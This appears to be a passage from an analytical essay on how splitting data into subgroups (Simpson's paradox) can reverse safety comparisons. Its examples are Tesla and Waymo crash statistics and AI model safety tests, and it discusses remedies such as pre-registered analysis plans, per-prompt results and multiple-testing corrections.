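A critic could still find a bad result for FSD by dividing the data further. Tesla also gives the figures by quarter for 2024 and 2025, which makes 32 combinations of quarter and road type. FSD has a higher crash rate than manual driving in five of them, including local access roads in October 2025 (1.16 for FSD against 1.03 for manual). Each of the five involves 25 or fewer FSD crashes, and in each the manual rate falls within the FSD rate's margin of error.

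The more serious objection is that drivers choose when to use FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it didn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres. By the E-value formula, an unmeasured factor could explain the remaining 48% gap if it were about 3.3 times as common in manual driving as in FSD driving and made crashes about 3.3 times as likely. An effect that large on crash risk is plausible, since manual drivers crash almost five times as often per mile on local access roads as on highways. It is much less clear that any unmeasured factor is 3.3 times as common in manual driving within each type of road.

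Tesla's method may also assign some crashes to the wrong group. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA requires companies to report crashes in which a system was on in the 30 seconds before impact. If FSD mishandles a situation and the driver takes over ten seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual. The FSD figures also come only from cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while Tesla's definition of the manual group has no such limit, so the two groups of cars may differ in age.

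In Tesla's table, manual drivers had about 3.5 times as many of these crashes per mile off highways as on them. Autopilot's lead in the 2018–2021 data disappears at a ratio of 2.3, and at 3.5, Autopilot would do about a third worse than manual driving. This is only suggestive, because the cars in Tesla's table are newer and Tesla defines highways more narrowly than Goodall does.

Tesla didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions. NHTSA referred questions about the safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment. In a letter dated 16 June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA's administrator whether the agency had ever evaluated the claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer, and whether it had requested the data behind them (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They requested answers by 6 July and added that Tesla's count might omit crashes violent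 enough to destroy a car's transmitter.

The senators also wanted companies to report mileage, road type and driving conditions along with their crashes. NHTSA collects crash reports but not mileage, so outsiders can't repeat even Goodall's simple adjustment on official data. According to the letter, the agency regards its reporting system as an early warning of defects, not as a basis for comparing companies.

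Tesla now has collision data from Europe as well. EVwire describes a dashboard with collision rates for about 70,000 FSD users in five countries, collected between April and August 2026. These drivers also choose when to switch the system on.

### Waymo's matched comparisons

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with no human driver. This removes one source of bias from its crash rates, because no one behind the wheel takes over in difficult moments. But Waymo still chooses where its cars operate, so a fair comparison has to use the crash rates of human drivers in the same places.

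Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) show in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* that freeway crash rates can differ widely between cities. All five authors work for Waymo. They used police reports and official mileage for 2023 to calculate that human drivers had 2.4 injury crashes per million miles on Atlanta's freeways and 0.7 on Phoenix's. Suppose a fleet drives exactly as safely as people do in each city but covers 90% of its freeway miles in Phoenix and the rest in Atlanta, while human drivers split theirs equally. The fleet would have 0.87 injury crashes per million miles and the humans 1.55, so the fleet would appear 44% safer only because it drove more in Phoenix.

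Their review also notes that several earlier studies understated the human crash rate, which works against driverless cars, by counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. A company counts every crash that one of its vehicles is in, so the human figure must count vehicles as well.

Waymo's published comparisons avoid these problems by comparing its taxis with passenger cars on ordinary streets in the same areas. The more recent studies also weight the comparison by where the taxis drove. Over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo researchers found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. A second study, covering 56.7 million miles, divided the crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. By early 2026,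 Waymo was claiming 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles (Fortune, 2026). In the same article, David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative said it was still unknown whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from outside Waymo, followed in July. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supported the work. The study was not fully independent of Waymo, because it relied on the company's mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers and others.

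Driverless-car companies must report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. When in doubt, they counted it. For 2021 to 2024, with freeways excluded, they found:

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's difference |
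|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The mixes of cities differ considerably, with Los Angeles accounting for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. If human drivers had Waymo's mix, their rate would be 3.84, and Waymo's would still be 67% lower. The choice of mix hardly matters here because Waymo's rate is far below the human rate in the three areas where it drives nearly all its miles.

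The comparison partly reverses in Austin, but that result is based on only two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% below the human rate. Dividing the data by crash type produces another partial reversal. Waymo had 19% more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers did, but this figure is based on three crashes, and its margin of error runs from 62% fewer to almost four times as many. A competitor could truthfully advertise either result, although neither gives much reason to think Waymo is worse than human drivers in Austin or around cyclists.

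Some imbalance remains within each city. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo does more of its driving on slow streets, but nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so Teoh and colleagues couldn't adjust for it. Their San Francisco figures for human drivers also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's cars stayed mostly in the city. But they counted doubtful incidents against Waymo, which probably understates its advantage. The results also don't apply to other driverless-car companies, which publish little or no mileage.

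### Comparing types of crash without mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026, no institution listed) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix in a national sample of police reports. This method doesn't require mileage, so the paper can include every company that reports crashes to NHTSA. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, sorted the companies' crash descriptions into types.

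The share of crashes that are of a given type can't show which cars crash more because, like a response-defined subgroup, it covers only cases selected by their outcome. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, another driver ran into the back of the Waymo car in 20% of Waymo's crashes, compared with 11% for human drivers. Per mile, this happened to Waymo's cars 40% less often than to human-driven cars. Its share was higher only because Waymo's rate of other crashes was lower by an even larger percentage.

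Jang's method is better suited to comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. Under every definition of a serious crash that Jang tried, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also smaller, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. Both results are consistent with the Waymo study at 56.7 million miles, which found large reductions in crashes at intersections and fewer single-vehicle crashes with injuries.

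Another result depended on the definition of a serious crash. Jang first counted a crash as serious if it caused a significant injury, set off an airbag or led to a tow. By that standard, sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction made up 2.2 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. But companies often tow a driverless car because a sensor has stopped working or their rules don't let it continue. When Jang counted a tow only if the other vehicle needed one, the ratio fell to 0.34. Crashes involving reversing cars went from 10.3 times the human share to none.

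The definition of "driverless" can also determine which companies' crashes are counted. Waymo records its driverless cars as having no operator, while its former rival Cruise recorded a remote one. An analyst who counts only cars recorded as having no operator gets 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024, of which 455 are Waymo's. Including cars with remote operators adds 120 crashes and brings in other companies.

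Injury comparisons also depend on a third property, whether anyone was in the car. Someone was hurt in 28% of the serious driverless crashes and 66% of those with human drivers, but about half of the driverless cars were empty. When the driverless car had passengers, someone was hurt in 44% of the crashes, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference.

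## Which split answers the safety question

Adjusting Autopilot's crash rate for road type made sense because road type affects both how often people crash and whether they switch Autopilot on. Adjusting for speed might not make sense. If a driving system crashes less because it drives more slowly, a comparison at equal speeds would remove part of what makes it safer. The arithmetic is the same for both adjustments, and either could reverse a result, so we can't choose between them from the numbers alone.

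### One table with two explanations

Suppose testers collect 400 responses from each of two models and divide them into two subgroups. The rates below come from a medical example in Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, with recoveries turned into unsafe responses:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup 1 | 70 of 100 (70%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Subgroup 2 | 90 of 300 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
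| All responses | 160 of 400 (40%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

Model A is safer overall, and model B is safer in both subgroups.

Now suppose subgroup 1 contains the hard prompts and subgroup 2 the easy ones. The testers had heard that B was difficult to trick, so they sent it most of the hard prompts. B's higher overall failure rate then comes from how the testers assigned the prompts, and B is the safer model. Half of the 800 prompts were hard. If both models had received that mix, A would have failed on 50% and B on 40%.

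Suppose instead that the testers assigned the prompts at random, and that subgroup 1 contains long answers and subgroup 2 short ones. B writes long answers to three-quarters of its prompts and A to only a quarter, and long answers have more room for harmful detail. Length is part of how each model behaves. Someone who switches from A to B gets more long answers, and their unsafe rate rises from 40% to 50%, so A is the safer model. Standardising by length would compare hypothetical versions of the models, with A writing long answers more often than it does and B less often.

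The counts are identical in both cases, so no statistical test could tell them apart. *Causal inference* recounts a version of a drug trial example that medical teachers use to make the same point. The figures stay the same, but the subgroup variable is relabeled from the patient's sex to their blood pressure after treatment. The drug can lower blood pressure but can't change anyone's sex, so the subgroup results are correct only when the variable is sex. *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox* (Arah, 2008) likewise treats the choice between the combined table and the subgroup tables as a causal question that statistical criteria can't settle.

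### Pearl's criterion

Simpson noticed in 1951 that the sensible reading depends on how the data came about. He trusted the subgroups in a medical example and the combined table in an example about a pack of cards. Pearl credits Miguel Hernán and colleagues with explaining the difference in 2011. In the medical example, sex was a common cause of the other two variables. In the card example, paint on the cards was a common effect of the other two variables, and sorting the cards by it created a relationship between them that wasn't there before.

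Pearl's own rule, the back-door criterion, covers both examples. It starts with a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Splitting by a property gives the right comparison between two models if

1. the choice of model doesn't affect the property, directly or indirectly, and
2. the property blocks every path between the model and the failures that has an arrow pointing into the model.

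Such a path is called a "back door" because it links the model to the failures without the model causing them. When testers give one model the harder prompts, difficulty affects both which model gets a prompt and whether it fails. Splitting by difficulty blocks that path. Splitting by answer length breaks the first condition, because the model affects how long its answers are. If the testers also assigned the prompts at random, there is no back door to block.

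If both conditions hold, standardising to the mix of the whole test gives the unsafe rate each model would have on all the prompts. The criterion therefore shows when to use the older method, as with the kidney stones.

It's tempting to simplify the rule to "split by anything fixed before the test", but Pearl shows that this can fail. Suppose two contractors each write 100 hard prompts and 100 easy ones. The testers give one contractor's prompts to model A, which fails on 40% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones. They give the other's to model B, which fails on 36% and 8%. Before the test, each contractor flags some prompts for legal review. A's contractor is cautious and flags all the hard prompts and half the easy ones. B's contractor flags only half the hard ones. If failures are equally common among flagged and unflagged prompts of the same difficulty, the results are:

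| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged prompts | 45 of 150 (30%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Unflagged prompts | 5 of 50 (10%) | 26 of 150 (17%) |
| All prompts | 50 of 200 (25%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |

B is safer on hard prompts, on easy prompts and overall, but it looks worse on both flagged and unflagged prompts because its prompts in each group are harder. B's flagged prompts are all hard, while a third of A's are easy. A's unflagged prompts are all easy, while a third of B's are hard. The flag existed before either model received a prompt, but it depended on both the contractor and the difficulty, so splitting by it creates an imbalance that the full data didn't have. A developer could defend such a split as "fixed in advance", but it would still mislead readers.

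Labels can also change their meaning between two tests. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average verbal score on the SAT, an American university admission test, rose from 501 in 1992 to 516 in 2002, but fell among students with every school grade from A+ to C. Schools had become more generous, so the best students at each grade had moved up to the next. Relabelling prompts could make a model look safer in the same way. Suppose a model fails on 2% of easy prompts, 10% of middling ones and 30% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. If testers count the middling prompts as easy, the failure rates are 6% for easy prompts and 30% for hard ones. If they count them as hard the next year, both rates fall, to 2% and 20%, even though the model is the same and its overall failure rate is still 14%.

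Sometimes a developer has a good reason to split by a property that the model affects. Birth-control pills can cause blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots too. Someone deciding whether to take the pill needs the total effect, so they shouldn't compare only women with the same pregnancy status. But a researcher isolating the chemical's effect has to take pregnancy into account. Similarly, splitting by length might help B's developer find out why B fails more often, and perhaps fix it by training B to write less.

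Even then, the table doesn't show what would happen if B wrote less. In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, Lindley and Novick (1979), citing the psychologist Frederic Lord, make this point about a plant variety that tends to grow tall. Data on plants that grew tall naturally don't show how much plants would yield if someone made them grow tall. B's short answers may be safe because B writes briefly when a request is harmless. If so, limiting the length of its answers might achieve very little.

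### Which cases the next one resembles

Lindley and Novick reached similar verdicts without relying on causation, which they thought nobody had defined well enough. They treat inference as reasoning from a set of cases to a new one, and the main problem is deciding which of the old cases the new one resembles. They call cases exchangeable if swapping them would not change the probabilities that someone assigns to their results.

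They used the same figures as Pearl to describe both patients and plants. Doctors had given a treatment mostly to men, who recovered more often than women whether or not they were treated. A new patient of unknown sex resembles the earlier patients of the same sex, but not the treated group as a whole, because three-quarters of that group were men. If half of such patients are men, the expected recovery rate is 40% with the treatment and 50% without it, so the patient should refuse it. For plants, the subgroups were tall and short, and a plant's variety affected its height. A new plant of the white variety resembles all the earlier white plants, of both heights. Its chance of a high yield is 50%, against 40% for the black variety, so the farmer should plant the white one.

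Pearl replies that causal considerations guided these judgements all along, and reports that Lindley later regretted avoiding them. Pearl's reply seems fair, since it's hard to explain why height should be treated differently from sex without mentioning that the variety affects the height. Lindley and Novick's approach is still useful to someone choosing a model, because to apply it they have to specify what the next request will look like.

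An overall unsafe rate has no definite value until someone specifies the mix of requests. If a share t of the requests in the difficulty example are hard, A's unsafe rate is (30 + 40t)% and B's is (20 + 40t)%. For a legal service where 90% of requests are hard, the rates are 66% for A and 56% for B. For a homework service where 10% are hard, they are 34% and 24%. B is 10 percentage points safer at both services, but comparing B's record at the legal service with A's at the homework service would make A look 22 points safer.

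Lindley and Novick discuss a patient from a different city than the people in the data. The disease may be more common there, which changes the mix of subgroups. People without the disease may also be more likely to have another illness that produces the same test result, which changes the rate within a subgroup. Both problems can affect safety tests, since a hospital may get more hard medical questions than the testers asked, and its doctors may word them differently. Reweighting the testers' results corrects for the first problem but not the second.

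A service's choice of model can change who uses the service. Pearl's version of the rule that equal mixes prevent a full reversal therefore applies only if an action leaves the mix unchanged. Suppose a service replaces A with B, and B's greater ability attracts people with harder requests, so that hard requests rise from a quarter to three-quarters of the total. The service's unsafe rate then rises from 40% to 50%, as in the first table, although B is safer on every kind of request. The overall rate is the right figure for the service's owner, who has to deal with the extra failures, but it may be the wrong one for society because the new users might otherwise have taken the same requests to a less safe model.

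### Sheep, goats and the limits of more data

A sceptic might doubt that a correct split always exists. One example imagines a shepherd who lives near Mount Olympus and wants to know whether Zeus prefers to throw lightning at sheep or at goats. After a year, the shepherd's records show the following:

| Animals compared | Sheep hit | Goats hit | Hit more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 of 25 (48%) | 13 of 25 (52%) | Goats |
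| Dark | 7 of 11 (64%) | 10 of 16 (63%) | Sheep |
| Light | 5 of 14 (36%) | 3 of 9 (33%) | Sheep |
| Striped | 7 of 11 (64%) | 10 of 16 (63%) | Sheep |
| Plain | 5 of 14 (36%) | 3 of 9 (33%) | Sheep |
| Dark and striped | 6 of 7 (86%) | 8 of 9 (89%) | Goats |
| Dark and plain | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | Goats |
| Light and striped | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | Goats |
| Light and plain | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | Goats |

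Zeus seems to prefer goats overall, sheep after a split by colour, sheep again after a split by stripes, and goats after a split by both. We can rule out chance by imagining a million times as many animals. Dai and Wang proved that splitting by another property could reverse the result again. The sceptic adds that real animals don't come in two colours. Their coats are darker or lighter, with many stripes or few, so the shepherd has to draw the lines somewhere, and the answer may depend on where. With enough splits, every animal is in a group of its own and has nothing to be compared with, and prompts vary in at least as many ways as animals do.

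One reply is that the shepherd only needs more data. With enough animals, every combination of properties would include both sheep and goats, so the shepherd could ignore the coarser splits and compare sheep with goats that were alike in every other recorded way. In this table, that comparison points to goats.

However, the amount of data needed grows very quickly with the number of properties. Twenty yes-or-no properties give more than a million combinations, and some combinations may never include both sides of the comparison. If one airline flies only by day and another only by night, no number of flights will show how they compare at the same hour. The list of relevant properties may also have no end.

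Pearl's criterion also suggests that more data can't show whether a split is appropriate, though it makes each subgroup's rate more precise. Splitting a billion responses by length, or a billion prompts by the contractors' flags, would still give the wrong answer to someone choosing between A and B. Comparing cases that match on every recorded property is safe only if the record leaves out properties like these.

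Safety testers can give both models the same prompts, so they can compare the models directly on even the most unusual prompt. The shepherd can't make such a comparison, because the same animal can't live through the year as both a sheep and a goat. But the testers still have to choose the prompts, so the sceptic's problem becomes deciding which users the test should represent.

Part of the trouble with the sheep and goats is also that the question is vague. If the shepherd wants to know which animals are more likely to be hit on this farm, the answer is goats, by 52% to 48%, and splitting the animals into subgroups can't change that. The splits matter only if the shepherd wants to know whether Zeus treats a goat differently from a sheep that looks the same.

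### Three meanings of "safer"

"Which model is safer?" is vague in a similar way. It can refer to the total harm that a model is likely to do in a particular use, to the harm it does to the people it treats worst, or to the chance that it ever causes a disaster. Suppose a service gets a million requests a month, 900,000 in English and 100,000 in Hindi, and can choose between three models (the figures are invented):

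| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate in English | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Unsafe rate in Hindi | 2% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Ordinary failures a month | 2,900 | 5,000 | 6,400 |
| Expected severe failures a month | 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one severe failure in a month | 86% | 63% | 1% |

X has the fewest ordinary failures, Y has the lowest failure rate for its worst group, and Z is by far the least likely to fail severely.

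To estimate total harm, the service needs an overall rate weighted by its own users. It should also weight failures by how much damage they do:

expected harm = n(w₁r₁h₁ + w₂r₂h₂ + … + wₖrₖhₖ),

where n is the number of requests, w and r are each subgroup's share and unsafe rate, and h is the average harm of a failure there. An ordinary unsafe rate gives every failure the same h. If one severe failure is as bad as 100 ordinary ones, X still does the least harm. Z does the least once a severe failure is as bad as about 1,760 ordinary ones.

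To compare safety for the worst-affected group, the service should use each model's highest subgroup failure rate, regardless of subgroup size. Hindi speakers make a tenth of the requests, so X's 2% failure rate in Hindi adds only 0.2 percentage points to its overall rate. But a Hindi speaker is 20 times as likely as an English speaker to get an unsafe answer from X. A full reversal doesn't affect this comparison, because a model that is safer in every subgroup must also have the lower worst rate. The result does depend on which groups are listed, since an unlisted group could have the highest failure rate.

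If a single failure could be catastrophic, neither overall rates nor subgroup rates help much. With a probability p of a severe failure on each request, the chance of at least one in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

X fails severely on two requests in a million, so a test with 1,000 typical prompts would miss the problem 99.8% of the time. All three models would probably get a perfect score. Testers have to search for the requests that cause such failures, and they learn more from finding one than from a low average failure rate. The formula also assumes that requests are independent, but someone who finds a prompt that works may share it, and many others may then use it.

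### Harm that an overall figure hides

Much of the discussion of Simpson's paradox warns against trusting subgroups that someone has chosen, but ignoring subgroups can be just as misleading. Even a table with several subgroups can hide a problem in their combinations. Kearns and colleagues give an example of a program that makes yes-or-no decisions about people, in a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. These are the shares who get a yes:

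| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checks race and sex separately finds perfect equality, even though every black woman and every white man is rejected. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering" and note that it can happen by accident. They found similar but less extreme patterns when they applied standard methods to real data.

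Checking every combination is hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated group, even among groups with simple definitions, is as hard as a well-known machine learning problem that nobody expects a fast method to solve in every case. In practice, ordinary learning programs often find such groups. Kearns and colleagues used them to train a model on crime data that had similar error rates across a very large family of groups, defined by 18 protected attributes, and still made useful predictions. Finding a badly treated group this way is evidence of harm, but an auditor who finds none can't be sure that none exists.

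*Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, the bias study mentioned at the start, shows how a plain average can hide harm. The researchers trained three small language models to avoid gender bias and then tested them on nine kinds of bias. One question describes parents choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, then asks which teacher is good. In the ambiguous version, the story has no relevant information, so the right answer is "Not answerable". In the clear version, the story adds that the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews. Half the questions on each kind of bias are ambiguous.

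Overall accuracy rose for every kind of bias in all three models. On questions about physical appearance, it changed like this:

| Model | All questions | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.7% → 75.1% | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 65.7% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.5% → 80.7% | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

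Each model got better at the clear questions and worse at the ambiguous ones, perhaps because it became more willing to name somebody. The declines on physical appearance were highly significant in all three models. The evidence for other kinds of bias is weaker. Only Llama got significantly worse on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and disability, and Qwen improved on those about disability.

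The split meets Pearl's criterion, because the researchers asked the same questions before and after training, and a question's ambiguity doesn't depend on the model. But the overall gain depends on the benchmark's equal mix of ambiguous and clear questions. Llama's accuracy fell by 14.3 points on ambiguous questions and rose by 20.3 on clear ones, so the training would lower its overall accuracy if more than about 59% of questions were ambiguous. The threshold is about 70% for Mistral and 78% for Qwen. People who ask a model to judge a stranger often give it very little information, so the share of ambiguous questions in real use could well exceed these thresholds.

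The two kinds of mistake also do different harm. A model that gets an ambiguous question wrong has picked out a person without evidence, often the one a stereotype would suggest. A model that gets a clear question wrong may only have been too cautious to answer, which the researchers think was common before the training. Overall accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so it can rise even as the model makes more unfounded judgements about people's appearance.

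## Ways to limit the reporter's choice

The right split depends on what a reader wants to know, so no rule can specify one table for every developer to publish. Rules can still require a developer to choose its table before it sees the results, or to share the data so that other people can build their own.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

In 1998, regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on ICH E9, a guideline on statistics in drug trials. It asks a company to describe its main analysis in the trial's protocol, the plan it writes before the trial starts. Only analyses in that plan can count as confirmatory. The guideline treats most subgroup analyses as exploratory and warns that regulators are unlikely to accept a conclusion about a drug's benefits or safety based only on exploratory subgroup analyses. CONSORT, a reporting checklist that many medical journals endorse,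 asks authors to separate the subgroup analyses they planned from the ones they added later.

A plan for comparing two AI models could likewise name the exact versions of the models, the prompts or the rule for drawing them, the number of attempts, the judge and its full instructions, the subgroups and the mix. It would also state how to handle server timeouts and prompts that turn out to be ambiguous. ICH E9 recommends that statisticians settle exclusions before they learn which patients got which treatment, and testers could similarly ask someone who hasn't seen the responses to decide which prompts to drop. In the earlier example, a developer reversed a comparison by dropping 31 hand-picked prompts, but dropping 31 without knowing the results would hardly change the gap.

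Researchers often break such plans. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Kasenda, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2014) compared 894 trial protocols with the articles that followed. Of the 252 protocols that planned a subgroup analysis, only 17 gave a clear hypothesis for one. In 81 articles, researchers wrote that they had planned their subgroup analyses, but in 28 cases the protocol didn't support this. In 86 articles, researchers claimed that a treatment worked differently in some subgroup, but only 36 of the protocols included any subgroup analysis.

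Plans still seem to help. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials on heart disease. Among those published before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on their main measure. Among those published later, when researchers had to register that measure in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same years, including better existing care for heart patients, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But Kasenda and colleagues could catch the 28 unsupported claims only because the protocols existed.

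Registering a plan in advance works less well for AI than for drug trials. A drug company can't quickly run a trial in secret and register it after seeing the results, but a developer can run most safety tests in hours, so it could look at the results before filing its plan. One remedy is for someone else to supply new prompts after the developer has filed. A developer could also file ten plans and mention only one, but a public register of every plan would close that loophole.

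A developer can take these steps while keeping its test prompts secret. It can publish a hash of its test file, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character in the file. The hash doesn't reveal the prompts, but an auditor who later receives the file can use it to confirm that the file is the original.

Advance specification prevents the developer from making choices based on the results. The developer can still plan a favourable test, for example by including few privacy prompts because it knows its model is weak on privacy. Advance specification costs little, but its main drawback is rigidity, since nobody can list in advance every way a new model might fail. Testers should keep looking for unexpected failures, as long as they label them as unexpected.

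### Releasing results prompt by prompt

A developer could also publish one row for each prompt, giving its language, category, length and source, along with each model's result. Readers could then apply their own mix of prompts, run the paired test, put excluded prompts back in, or divide the data by a property the developer ignored. They could also use more elaborate statistical methods that require each model's result on each question. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tried one such method on 22 models and three benchmarks. It estimates how difficult each question is and how much each source of variation contributes to the uncertainty.

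Readers can use the rows described above to check the arithmetic and to divide the results by any property on the list. The rows don't include the text of any prompt or response, so publishing them avoids the usual objection that releasing prompts helps attackers and spoils the test for later models.

Without seeing the prompts, a reader can't tell whether the developer labelled one "ambiguous" because it was ambiguous or because its model failed. To check the labels, an auditor needs private access to the text, so that they can relabel the prompts, run a different judge and publish only the resulting counts. Private access requires secure computers and vetted staff, and it carries some risk of leaks. It also gives the public much less than open data would, because everyone else has to trust the auditor.

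Open results could also let critics choose subgroups to suit their argument, as developers are suspected of doing. Anyone with 1,000 rows and eight properties can search for a subgroup in which the safer model looks worse. If both models answered the same prompts, the critic can't find a full reversal but can nearly always find a partial one. The developer could limit this by releasing a random half of the rows and leaving the other half with an auditor. Critics would search the first half as much as they liked, and the auditor would check their best finding once on the second half. A subgroup that stood out by luck in the first half would be no more likely than any other to stand out in the second.

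A developer that releases its results for each prompt no longer controls the splits, weights and exclusions within a test, but it can still choose not to mention some tests at all.

### Reporting every subgroup, its uncertainty and several mixes

A complete table is the least demanding measure, because it requires only counts that the developer already has. Take the example from the section on same-prompt comparisons, in which A failed on 50 of 1,000 prompts and B on 80. With sizes and 95% intervals, the subgroups look like this:

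| | Prompts | A's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 600 | −1.2 | −2.7 to 0.4 |
| Other languages | 400 | 9.3 | 6.0 to 12.5 |

B's developer could still advertise B as safer in English, but a reader could see that the data don't establish this. The data do establish that A's lead depends on language, because the two leads differ by 10.4 points, or 5.7 standard errors. Comparing the leads directly in this way is called a test for interaction, and it is a better guide to whether subgroups matter than checking which are individually significant. In the study by Kasenda and colleagues, only about a third of the protocols with subgroup analyses planned a test for interaction.

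The developer should also show how the overall gap changes with the mix, since users differ:

| Share of English | A's overall lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.1 | 3.0 to 7.1 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 |
| 80% | 0.9 | −0.5 to 2.3 |

A stays ahead at all three mixes, but its lead at 80% is small enough to be due to chance, and B would overtake it at about 89%. A company whose users mostly write in English could find the result for its own mix. Someone still has to decide which mixes are plausible, and a developer could choose a range that ends just before B overtakes A. Reporting the mix at which the models tie avoids that problem.

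Intervals like these account for chance in the choice of prompts but not for variation due to the judge, which more prompts don't reduce. An unsafe rate of 10% on 10,000 prompts has a margin of error of 0.6 points, but in the experiment by Zhang described earlier, rewording the judge's instructions moved a model's rate by up to 10.8 points. A developer that publishes narrow intervals from one judge may therefore be giving readers false confidence. Repeating the scoring with several judges fixes this but multiplies the cost of scoring.

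### Correcting for multiple tests

The simplest way to reduce the 40% chance of a lucky lead among 20 subgroups, calculated earlier, is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 subgroups the threshold becomes

0.05 / 20 = 0.0025.

The chance of a false lead in at least one subgroup, for either model, is then at most 20 × 0.0025 = 5%, even if the subgroups overlap. If they are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.9975²⁰ = 4.9%, and the chance of a false lead for the developer's own model falls from 40% to about 2.5%.

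To pass the new threshold, a lead has to reach 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the earlier example with 50 prompts per model in each subgroup, the lead needed rises from about 12 points to about 18. Keeping the same 80% chance of detecting a real difference would require about 1.9 times as many prompts.

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a gentler method in 1995. It accepts that a few leads may be false but aims to keep them to 5% of those reported, on average. The tester sorts the results from the smallest p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the models were equally safe) to the largest, and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The last result to pass counts as significant, along with all those above it. Suppose four of the 20 subgroups have p-values below 0.05:

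| Subgroup | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.0004 | 0.0025 (passes) | 0.0025 (passes) |
| Weapons | 0.003 | 0.0025 (fails) | 0.005 (passes) |
| Privacy | 0.012 | 0.0025 (fails) | 0.0075 (fails) |
| Hate speech | 0.04 | 0.0025 (fails) | 0.01 (fails) |

Without a correction, the developer could advertise all four.

Both methods need an honest count of the subgroups examined. For 100 subgroups, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0005. Both work best when combined with a plan filed in advance, because the plan fixes the count.

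Corrections for multiple comparisons can also help a developer hide bad news. Suppose a new model's true unsafe rate in some category is 18%, up from 10% for the old model, and each model is tested on 200 prompts in that category. An ordinary significance test would detect the rise about 64% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories, it would do so only about 24% of the time, and otherwise the developer could truthfully report "no significant regressions". A false alarm about safety usually leads only to a second test, while a missed regression may hurt somebody. It seems reasonable to require the correction when a developer claims a lead, but not when investigating possible regressions.

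### Letting an outsider choose

All these measures still let the developer decide which tests exist. An outside tester who picks the prompts, the judge and the subgroups takes that decision away from the developer, but reasonable testers pick differently. The five benchmarks in Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked models quite differently on privacy, even though no developer had arranged for them to disagree. An outsider testing through a public service also can't see what the developer left out of its own report.

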